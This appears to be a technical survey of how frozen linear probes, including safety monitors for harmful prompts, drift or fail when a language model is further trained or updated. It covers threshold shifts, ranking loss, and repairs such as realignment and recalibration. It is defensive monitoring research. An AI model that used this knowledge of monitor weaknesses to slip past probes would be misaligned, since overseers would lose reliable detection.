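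3. The probe's score depends on what has changed. The score is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so this holds unless the weights happen to cancel the change.
4. The frozen probe's scores therefore change, and it can make more errors although a refit probe does not.

If a newly trained probe can still separate the texts by concept, the frozen probe's failure does not show that the concept was lost. A new threshold will repair the frozen probe only if its old weights still rank the texts well, which usually requires the concept direction to have stayed roughly the same. Neither probe provides evidence that the model still uses the concept as it did before, because that depends on the concept's causal role.

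### The frozen score under an affine change

A simple model of the change between checkpoints is

$$x' = Ax + c,$$

where $x$ is a text's activation at the earlier checkpoint and $x'$ its activation at the later one. The matrix $A$ can stretch, shrink, rotate and mix the coordinates, and the vector $c$ moves every activation by the same amount. Real changes fit this form only approximately. The frozen probe's new score is

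$$s' = w\cdot(Ax + c) + b = (A^\top w)\cdot x + w\cdot c + b .$$

Applying the frozen probe to the later checkpoint is therefore the same as applying a different probe, with weights $A^\top w$ and constant $b + w\cdot c$, to the earlier one. For a group of texts with mean $m_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ at the earlier checkpoint, the new scores have mean and variance

$$\mu'_k = w\cdot(Am_k + c) + b, \qquad \sigma_k'^2 = w^\top A\,\Sigma_k A^\top w .$$

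If the benign scores (those of texts without the concept) are roughly normal with mean $\mu'_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma'_0$, the false-positive rate at the old threshold $T$ is $1-\Phi\big((T-\mu'_0)/\sigma'_0\big)$. Shire and Kim also use the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores to explain changes in the false-positive rate.

The ranking depends on different quantities. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, state the textbook formula for normally distributed scores:

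$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\, w}} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two group means and $\Sigma$ is the average covariance within the groups, both measured on the checkpoint under test. The shift $c$ moves both groups equally, so it doesn't appear. The weights with the highest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so the best probe puts little weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

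If $A$ is invertible, the later activations contain all the information in the earlier ones. The weights $\tilde w = (A^{-1})^\top w$ and the constant $\tilde b = b - \tilde w\cdot c$ give every text the same score as before. Refitting the probe on enough training data can produce weights at least as good as these.

### A worked example

Suppose benign scores are normal with mean 0 and positive scores are normal with mean 4, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives 1% false positives. The table shows how the frozen probe performs after each of three changes. The last column gives the true-positive rate after resetting the threshold to restore 1% false positives.

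| Change | False positives | True positives | AUROC | True positives with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 95% | 0.998 | 95% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 0.998 | 95% |
| All scores multiplied by 1.5 | 6.0% | 99.3% | 0.998 | 95% |
| One coordinate's standard deviation rises from 10 to 60 | 23% | 70% | 0.82 | 15% |

Raising or stretching all the scores doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same and a new threshold repairs the probe completely. If every score fell by 1, the failure would be easier to miss, because false positives would drop to 0.04%, which looks like an improvement, while true positives would drop to 75%.

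In the last row, the probe has a weight of 0.05 on a coordinate that is independent of the concept and of the rest of the score. At the earlier checkpoint, this coordinate contributes a variance of $(0.05\times10)^2 = 0.25$ to the score, and the other coordinates contribute 0.75. At the later checkpoint, it contributes $(0.05\times60)^2 = 9$, which raises the total variance to 9.75 and the standard deviation to 3.12. The AUROC falls to $\Phi\big(4/(3.12\sqrt2)\big) \approx 0.82$.

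A refit probe would give this coordinate a weight close to zero and reach an AUROC of 0.9995, slightly better than the original probe. The original probe's weight of 0.05 came from a chance pattern in its training texts and hardly mattered while the coordinate was small.

The weights of the frozen and refit probes look almost identical. If the weights on the other coordinates have a total length of 1, the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.999. Ying and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes the data into account. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, with both groups pooled, and it is 0.59 in the example. In their tests on three language models and 24 datasets, it accounted for at least 93% of the variation in how well probes transferred to new data, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%.

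Varshney constructed similar failures in 64-dimensional data. A large shift lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% but left the AUROC unchanged. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, the AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

To tell the two failures apart, Varshney suggests regressing the new scores on the old scores of the same texts, which requires no labels. In the worked example, plotting the new benign scores against the old ones gives an exact straight line after the shift or the stretch. After the coordinate grows, the correlation between the old and new benign scores is only 0.72, and a new threshold won't be enough because the points scatter around the line.

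### Which geometric change causes which failure

If the mean offset changes by $c$, every score moves by $w\cdot c$. The change will usually be nearly perpendicular to $w$, but it can still matter. In the earlier example of a 1,000-coordinate cloud whose offset turns by 90 degrees, the centre moves by 4.2. For a probe with weights of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the typical shift in score is $4.2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.13. The activations scatter by only 0.03 in any one direction, so this shift is about four standard deviations, enough to carry most benign texts past a threshold set at 2.3 standard deviations.

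A uniform change in activation norm stretches the weighted sum $w\cdot x$, but not the constant $b$. If every activation becomes $a$ times as long, the new score is

$$s' = a\,s + (1-a)\,b .$$

The stretched scores in the table are for $b = 0$. In practice $b$ may be large, because it has to cancel the contribution of the mean offset. If the offset contributes 40 to the weighted sum and $b = -40$, lengthening the activations by 5% adds 2 to every score and raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 38%. A large mean offset therefore makes a frozen probe sensitive to small changes in norm.

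Larger writing weights can also lengthen every activation by 5% without changing any of the model's predictions, and this can be enough to make a frozen probe fail.

Uniform growth in activation norm preserves the probe's ranking of texts, but growth that differs from text to text can change it. Dividing each activation by its own length corrects for both kinds of growth. However, if a single outlier dimension grows, this division shrinks all the other coordinates, so the probe's score still changes.

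An outlier dimension whose average value changes has the same effect as any other shift in the mean. If its variance grows, it damages the ranking, as in the table. Massive activations can have either effect. A massive activation that hardly varies from text to text adds a nearly constant amount to the score of a probe that reads that token. But many probes average the activations of all tokens, which divides the massive activation by the number of tokens. A massive activation of 1,000 with a probe weight of 0.05 then adds 1 to the score of a 50-token text and 0.5 to that of a 100-token text. As the massive activation grows, the score depends more on text length.

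Changes in the spectrum can damage the probe's ranking of examples even if no coordinate grows, because a good probe often uses one coordinate to cancel noise in another. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept, independent noise with standard deviation 1, and a background signal with standard deviation 10. Another coordinate contains only the background signal. A probe with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the background and separates examples with and without the concept by 4 standard deviations. If the second coordinate shrinks by 30%, three tenths of the background remains in the score. The standard deviation of the score rises from 1 to 3.2, and the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.81. Refitting the probe changes the second weight to −1.43 and restores the original AUROC.

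When the concept direction rotates, the separation itself shrinks. Tsatsos shows that if both groups are round clouds of equal spread and the direction turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's weights, the separation along the probe is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. At 30 degrees, the separation of 4 in the worked example becomes 3.46. The AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the true positive rate at the old threshold falls from 95% to 87%.

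Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the angles alone don't determine how much separation a frozen probe keeps. On the four models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, Tsatsos's frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

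### What regularisation and standardisation do

The weight a probe puts on a large coordinate depends on how the probe was fitted. Most probes use L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. On raw activations, this favours large coordinates. To change the score by 0.5 when it moves by one standard deviation, a coordinate with standard deviation 10 needs a weight of 0.05, while one with standard deviation 1 needs a weight of 0.5 and incurs 100 times the penalty.

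Least-squares fitting makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the coordinates are centred and uncorrelated, and the fit minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. Then

$$w_j = \frac{\hat c_j}{s_j^2 + \lambda},$$

where $s_j$ is the coordinate's standard deviation and $\hat c_j$ its covariance with the label in the training sample. For a coordinate unrelated to the concept, $\hat c_j$ is pure sampling error, with a typical size of $s_j\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the label's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of training texts. The table gives the typical noise that two such coordinates add to the score with $\lambda = 1$, in units of $\varepsilon$, when the probe is fitted and at a later checkpoint.

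| Coordinate | Raw activations, at fitting | Raw, later | Standardised, at fitting | Standardised, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, standard deviation from 10 to 60 | 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ordinary, standard deviation from 0.1 to 6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 |

Standardising gives all coordinates the same scale, so the probe relies less on existing outliers, which halves the noise when one of them grows. But the probe still divides later activations by the old standard deviations, so an ordinary coordinate that grows sixtyfold adds sixty times as much noise as before. With standardised inputs, growth in an ordinary coordinate therefore harms the probe far more than growth in an existing outlier.

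The growth factors in the table are invented, but ordinary coordinates do become outliers. Most of Pythia-12B's final outlier dimensions did so after step 4,000. A researcher who standardises at an early checkpoint should therefore expect some coordinates to become large relative to their old standard deviations.

Stronger regularisation helps in both cases because it shrinks weights that arose by chance. It also shrinks the weights that cancel noise, which moves the probe towards the plain difference of means. Shire and Kim chose the regularisation strength by testing on held-out prompts from the model the probe was fitted on, and the best setting was several hundred times stronger than their software library's default. Because this test used only the original model, the setting it selected may not be the one that works best on other checkpoints.

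### What each correction undoes

A researcher can transform the later activations to resemble the earlier ones and then apply the frozen probe, instead of refitting it. Let $m$, $s_j$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean, standard deviations and covariance of activations on some reference texts at the earlier checkpoint, and let $m'$, $s'_j$ and $\Sigma'$ be the same quantities at the later one.

Centring replaces $x'$ with $x' - m' + m$. This undoes any common shift but not stretching, so the scores multiplied by 1.5 in the example would remain too spread out.

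Standardising replaces each coordinate with

$$m_j + s_j\,\frac{x'_j - m'_j}{s'_j}.$$

This undoes a shift and any rescaling of individual coordinates, including uniform norm growth and the growth of outlier dimensions. In the worked example, it brings the coordinate's standard deviation from 60 back to 10 and the AUROC back to 0.998. It can't undo a change that mixes coordinates, such as a rotation.

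Whitening computes $z' = \Sigma'^{-1/2}(x'-m')$, which gives the cloud variance 1 in every direction. If the change between checkpoints is affine and invertible, the whitened activations at the two checkpoints are related by

$$z' = Qz, \qquad Q = \Sigma'^{-1/2}A\,\Sigma^{1/2},$$

and because $\Sigma' = A\Sigma A^\top$, the matrix $Q$ satisfies $QQ^\top = I$. Whitening thus removes all the stretching and leaves a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The covariance gives no information about this rotation, since a round cloud has the same covariance whichever way it turns. Unless $Q$ is close to the identity, a probe fitted on whitened activations will still fail.

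Whitening also requires a lot of data. The covariance matrix of 1,000 texts in 4,096 coordinates has at least 3,097 eigenvalues of zero, which whitening can't invert. Dividing by tiny eigenvalues magnifies the noise in those directions. Researchers usually add a small constant to the eigenvalues or keep only the leading directions, but as the SciQ ablation showed, the leading directions may contain little of the information a probe needs.

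An orthogonal Procrustes map uses the pairing between activations, that is, the fact that $x_i$ and $x'_i$ come from the same text. It looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert R(x'_i - m') - (x_i - m)\rVert^2 .$$

The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_i (x_i-m)(x'_i-m')^\top$. Together with the centring, this map undoes a shift and a rotation. It preserves the lengths of centred activations and the angles between them, so it can't undo norm growth or any change in the spectrum.

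Whitening both clouds and then applying a Procrustes map undoes any invertible affine change, and so does fitting an unrestricted linear map from $x'$ to $x$ by regression. But regression predictions have lower variance than the values they predict, so the false-positive rate at the old threshold can change even if the probe still ranks examples the same way. If the mapped activations reproduce only 80% of the variance of the old benign scores, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.89 of its old value, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

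The choice of reference texts matters as much as the choice of correction. Suppose a researcher computed $m$ on a training set with equal numbers of benign and positive texts, whose average score in the worked example was 2. If the researcher then computes $m'$ on benign texts only, centring raises the average benign score from 0 to 2 and the false-positive rate to 37%, even if the model hasn't changed. Shire and Kim saw this kind of overshoot when they standardised on traffic that was almost entirely benign.

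Centring, standardising, whitening and rotation apply the same transformation to every text, using averages over the reference set, so they generally can't undo a change that affects only some texts. Suppose one tenth of the benign texts are medical questions, and their scores rise by 2 while all other scores stay the same. The overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.6%. A new threshold brings it back to 1%, but true positives fall from 95% to about 76%, and medical questions account for about 96% of the remaining false positives.

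No correction can restore information that the model no longer represents. If the separation between the two groups shrinks from 4 standard deviations to 1 in the best available direction, even a refit probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.76. A loss like this is a change in the concept by any definition.

### Is a full linear map a change of representation?

A sceptic can object that if a frozen probe works only after a full linear map, the representation has changed, and calling the concept "unchanged" is just a matter of definition. An unrestricted linear map between activations with 4,096 coordinates has about 17 million parameters. With fewer paired texts than coordinates, it can usually match the pairs exactly, whatever the two checkpoints represent. Since even a random network can support a linear readout, a good linear map might show only that both sets of activations are rich.

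*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two models that give identical scores to every output on every input. Each model computes its scores by multiplying its last activation by a matrix. If the activations span the whole space and the matrices have full rank, an invertible linear map must relate the two models' last activations. If the models also add a learned constant to each score, the map is affine. Any invertible map is possible, because the last matrix can compensate for it. A probe trained on one model's activations can therefore give different scores on the other's unless it is transformed to match, even though the models' outputs are identical.

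Lee and Kondor prove this only for the last activation. In the middle of a transformer, many later layers read the residual stream, and normalisation and residual additions restrict which maps those layers could compensate for. A linear map between the middle layers of two checkpoints may therefore reflect a real change in what the model computes. One way to check is to map the earlier checkpoint's activations into the later one's coordinates, run the later checkpoint's remaining layers on them, and see whether the predictions change.

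The texts used to fit the map also matter. A refit probe learns from labelled examples of the concept, so its success shows only that the concept is separable. A map fitted on unrelated texts receives no information about the concept, so if the frozen probe works after such a map, the concept has kept its relation to the rest of the activation. This is stronger evidence than a successful refit. The untrained checkpoint, with its random starting weights, again serves as a control. If a map fitted from it makes the probe work just as well, the result is weak evidence about what training preserved.

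After a general linear map $A$, the probe's new weights $(A^{-1})^\top w$ can point in almost any direction relative to the old weights $w$, and the angles between activations change too. A rotation in 4,096 coordinates has about 8 million free parameters, but it preserves every angle and every covariance eigenvalue. A shift or a uniform stretch changes even less, since it leaves the concept direction unchanged. The most informative result for a frozen probe is therefore the simplest correction that restores its performance on texts not used to fit it.

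## What experiments show about frozen probes on later models

To test this argument directly, a researcher would fit a linear probe for some concept at one pretraining checkpoint, apply it unchanged at a later one, and compare it with a new probe fitted at the later checkpoint. Nobody seems to have published that test for ordinary concept probes across a full pretraining run. Researchers who freeze probes mostly start from a model that has finished pretraining, and those who study pretraining checkpoints mostly refit the probe at each one.

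### Probes on pretraining checkpoints

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) provides the closest evidence from large models. It trains probes to predict a model's performance on a task, then applies them to later checkpoints of the same run. In OLMo 3, the AUROC of a probe using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. Submodel probes transferred much better. One trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. In Apertus-8B, a submodel probe from step 400,000 reached 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

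So some probes stay usable over most of a long run. But neither kind is a linear concept probe, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the scores could have drifted substantially without affecting the reported AUROCs.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found much faster decay, with working probes falling to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. An affine map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted without labels on pairs from the same texts, restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest also required stretching and mixing within a few dozen directions (a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64).

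This is the clearest case of a frozen probe failing completely while the information stays in the activations. However, the study is about training models so that a probe can decode their activations, and frozen probes may decay at a different speed in ordinary pretraining.

The other work on pretraining checkpoints can't detect this failure, because it refits the probes at each checkpoint. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. They used the last token's activation from each text in five datasets, which covered truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and typing errors. For each dataset they trained a new classifier at each of the 32 layers of every checkpoint, or 11,520 classifiers per dataset. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest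 in the middle layers.

Each of these classifiers used activations from only one checkpoint. In the worked example where one coordinate grows sixfold, the refit probe's AUROC stays above 0.999 while the frozen probe's falls to 0.82, so a plot of refit accuracy would be flat. Applying each of the 11,520 classifiers to the other checkpoints would test how well frozen probes transfer, without any new training.

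Qian and colleagues provide one piece of evidence that a direction can last. They computed a difference-of-means vector for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The model's score for answers that are both truthful and informative rose from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for a vector computed from the chat model itself. The truthfulness direction therefore still worked after the second half of pretraining and some fine-tuning. But Qian and colleagues searched for a suitable layer and strength, so the result doesn't show that a setting fixed in advance would have worked. It also doesn't test whether a probe's threshold would still work.

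Refitting at each checkpoint also shows whether and when a concept becomes separable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models prompts that pair several names with tasks, followed by distracting words and a question about one of the names. A probe used the activation at the last position to pick the right task from 25 candidates. With the layer fixed, its accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.26 at the first checkpoint to 0.97 at the last. In Pythia-410M, the probe never did reliably better than guessing among the tasks in the prompt.

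A concept like this one doesn't stay the same over the whole run. A probe frozen early would do worse than one refit late in training, even if the geometry had not moved, because the late model separates the answers better. A fair test therefore compares the frozen probe's accuracy on the later model with that of a refit probe and with its own accuracy at the checkpoint where it was fitted.

Separability changes much less in late pretraining. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) scored linear probes on seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B. Probe scores (from 0 to 1) rose by about 0.03 in OLMo 3 and by less than 0.01 in Apertus. The effective rank in Apertus also stayed at roughly 0.64 to 0.67 of its maximum.

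### False-positive rates after a model update

Shire and Kim ran the most careful tests of frozen probes, on 16 updates between released models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total. Each probe reads the average activation over a prompt's tokens. In the worst case, the update of Mistral-7B from its base model (the model straight after pretraining) to its chat version, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

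Nine comparisons start from a base model, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly start from a model that already had some post-training. In this second group, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in the other six. The groups also differ in how Shire and Kim formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the gap. The table shows seven of the comparisons.

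| Update | False positives, multiple of the old rate | True positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
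| OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The multiples average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, which is why the first is 17.4 and not 15.)

In the first six rows, scores rose for both harmful and benign prompts, so the probe caught more harmful prompts and raised more false alarms. In the last row, the scores fell, and the probe missed almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts.

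The Llama update is the closest of these to a step between pretraining checkpoints, since both models are base models. The probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled, yet its AUROC changed by no more than 0.0002. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity between sets of activations, was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer. So the rise in false positives was not visible in AUROC or the similarity score. An update from one Mistral-7B base model to the next left the false-positive rate unchanged at the layer chosen for the probe, but nearly tripled it at the worst layer. Both updates also changed how the model encodes token positions, so the change in weights may not be the only cause of the extra false positives.

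With 1,000 benign prompts, the ten highest scores set the threshold for 1% false positives, so the actual rate varies from sample to sample even on the old model. On one dataset, only two of the seven updates, Mistral's and Gemma's, stood out from this variation at the 1% target. At a 5% target, six did, including the Llama update, whose rate rose by a factor of 1.8. Small multiples in the table are therefore weak evidence on their own, but sampling noise alone doesn't explain the overall pattern.

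The concept stayed separable. When Shire and Kim refitted the probes on the updated models, the median change in AUROC across layers was typically +0.002. With a small neural network in place of the linear probe, false positives still at least doubled in seven of nine comparisons, compared with eight for the linear probe.

### A shift and a stretch of the benign scores

To explain the change in false positives, Shire and Kim took the old benign scores $s$ and moved them so that they had the mean and standard deviation of the new ones:

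$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities after it. They then counted how many of the moved scores lie above the old threshold. Before they had any scores for these updates, they recorded a prediction that this method would work in most cases. It estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, where each case is one update at one layer.

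Many of those 63 cases are easy to match because they hardly changed. Among the 22 that did change, the model was within a factor of 1.5 in 77%. With the new mean but the old spread, this fell to 41%, so the change in spread matters too. The model needs the mean and spread of the benign scores after the update, so it can explain a change but not forecast it.

The spread of the benign scores matters a lot at a 1% target. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, and an update raises their mean from 0 to 1 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.25. The false-positive rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to 14.4%. If only the mean had changed, the rate would have risen to 9.2%.

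A probe's false positive rate sometimes changes much more on one group of benign prompts than on the rest, as in the earlier example of medical questions. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false positives rose by only 17% on ordinary benign prompts, but the probe flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which have alarming wording, 2.2 times as often.

### Which updates move a probe most

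Several studies suggest that probe directions change more between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, than during later stages. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a direction for whether a prompt looks like a test at each stage of OLMo's training. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Directions from the three post-training stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another.

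*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) likewise found that linear probes transfer better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which a fixed threshold drifted more when the update started from the base model than from a post-trained one.

However, more training doesn't necessarily mean more drift. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on three kinds of text for 25, 100 and 400 steps. On all three, the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps. The number of steps between two pretraining checkpoints is therefore a poor guide to how far a frozen probe's false-positive rate will have drifted.

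The effect also depended on the fine-tuning text. At the worst layer, 25 steps on a set of safety examples raised the false-positive rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. The type of text a model sees between two pretraining checkpoints might matter in the same way, for example when developers switch to a new data mix near the end of pretraining.

### Why some studies find large losses in ranking

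Frozen probes did much worse in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Each probe was then applied unchanged to versions of the same model that had been either quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight to save memory) or fine-tuned with LoRA or QLoRA, which is LoRA on top of a quantised model. The 2,520 results cover these conditions at six layers and with five random subsets of the training texts.

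| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | none |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation is designed to preserve a model's outputs, and it seems to keep the activations that a probe uses nearly the same too. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. In a subset of 42 cases, a probe refitted on the changed model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the concept was usually still separable.

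None of the 18 comparisons in Shire and Kim's study would count as a failure by Duan's criteria, which set the limits in the last two columns of the table. Tsatsos also found little loss in ranking. AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027 when probes from four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models) were applied to models trained from them.

The token position a probe reads probably explains part of the disagreement. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, where the model is about to start its answer, while those of Shire and Kim average over the prompt's tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared these positions for probes transferred between base and post-trained models. Over the text tokens, the average loss in separation was at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. At the answer position, post-training had reorganised the information, and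 in four of six model families even probes trained and tested on the same model did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training.

When Shire and Kim repeated some of their tests at the last position, the AUROC for OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning fell by 0.048, just short of the 0.05 that Duan counts as a large drop. That run also used a newly chosen layer and regularisation strength, so the change in position may not be the only cause.

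Regularisation and the amount of training data may also matter. Duan's probes each learned from at most about 600 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates in either model, so their weights could easily reflect chance patterns in the data. Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples and very strong regularisation. With their software's weaker default regularisation, the largest AUROC drop at any layer was 0.157 instead of 0.106. They don't claim to know why their drops are so much smaller than Duan's.

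### Losses that refitting does not recover

After most of these updates, a refit probe did as well as the original. Ravulapalli and Chadha found an exception when they followed a version of OLMo-3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. They tested probes on matching names with tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

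The frozen probe lost 0.150 and the refit probes lost 0.072, so freezing accounts for only about half of the decline. The rest suggests that the pairing had become harder for any linear probe of this kind to read from the activations. The model's own accuracy on prompts with ten pairs also fell over the same training, from 0.59 to 0.51.

The half that comes from freezing could reflect a common shift in the activations rather than a rotation of the concept's directions. This probe computes a score $w_k\cdot x + b_k$ for each candidate task $k$ and picks the highest. If every activation shifts by $c$, the score of candidate $k$ changes by $w_k\cdot c$, which differs between candidates, so the shift can change which one the probe picks. New values of $b_k$ would undo that, just as a new threshold does for a two-class probe.

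The loss is less certain in the refit probes than in the frozen one. In another measurement on the same training run, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in a refit probe's accuracy. They studied only one run, and its raw data are not yet public.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

Duan tried repairs in order of the resources they required, starting with realignment, which fits a linear map from the updated model's activations back to the old model's, using unlabelled texts run through both models. Of 216 cases, 111 needed a repair, and realignment was enough in all 111. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the gain came from matching the same texts across the two models.

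A repair counted as sufficient if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. This standard is lenient and doesn't test the threshold. The next repair on Duan's list was to recalibrate the scores. If recalibration only shifts and stretches them, it can't change the AUROC, so this standard could not have shown that recalibration was needed.

Shire and Kim tested several repairs at the old 1% false-positive target. The table shows the false-positive rate after each repair, as a multiple of that target, for the nine comparisons that start from a base model.

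| Repair | False-positive rate, multiple of the target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| New threshold from fresh benign prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Threshold kept at the same rank among unlabelled prompts, 1% of them harmful | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| New means and standard deviations, from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| New means and standard deviations, from prompts that are 99% benign | 4.7 to 24 |
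| Realignment by regression | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine |
| Realignment by a rotation (Procrustes) | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in six |

Resetting the threshold worked best. It requires the stored prompts, not just their old scores, because they must be run through the updated model. It doesn't fully restore detection, since a probe that ranks texts slightly worse catches fewer harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate. After the update from Mistral's base model to its chat version, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

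Keeping the threshold at the same rank is fragile because the resulting threshold depends on how common harmful prompts are. When their share rose from 1% to 5%, the extra harmful prompts filled the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe missed most harmful prompts.

The two studies of realignment are consistent. Duan measured ranking after it had degraded. In the updates that Shire and Kim studied, ranking was nearly intact, so realignment had little to repair and only disturbed the scores near the threshold. Regression likely did worse than a rotation partly because of shrinkage. A probe that still ranks well therefore needs only a new threshold, while one that ranks poorly needs realignment or refitting first, then a new threshold computed from the resulting scores.

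Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refit one, but sometimes did worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fit the probe on each activation's similarities to the activations of a fixed set of texts, called anchors, instead of on its coordinates. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two unrelated models whose activations have the same number of coordinates. A standard probe moved from one to the other averaged an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. A probe using 300 anchors averaged 0.94, close to the 0.97 of a probe used on the model it was trained on. The standard probe's failure also shows that two versions of one model must have a lot in common for a frozen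 probe to work at all.

### Links to offsets, outliers, norms and rank

The best-supported link is to the mean offset. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiment, the average benign activation moved far, but almost perpendicular to the probe's weights. After 25 steps on safety examples, it had moved by 51, in units where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The cosine between this movement and the weights was 0.04, giving a component along the weights of about 2.1. After 25 steps on general instructions, it had moved by 29 with a cosine of −0.001, giving a component of about −0.04. The safety examples changed the false-positive rate far more, as these components would suggest.

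Recomputing only the mean of each coordinate, and not the standard deviation, also gave about three-quarters of the benefit of full restandardisation. That figure pools seven updates, and in five of them the benefit was too uncertain to work out what share came from the means.

The evidence on activation norms and outlier dimensions is indirect. The spread of benign scores changed in many of these updates, which either larger activation norms or a growing outlier dimension could cause. But if a coordinate unrelated to the concept had grown enough to matter, the AUROC would have fallen, as it did in the worked example. It hardly moved in the tests by Shire and Kim, which is evidence against a large effect from such a coordinate there. In Duan's tests it often fell, so a large effect remains possible.

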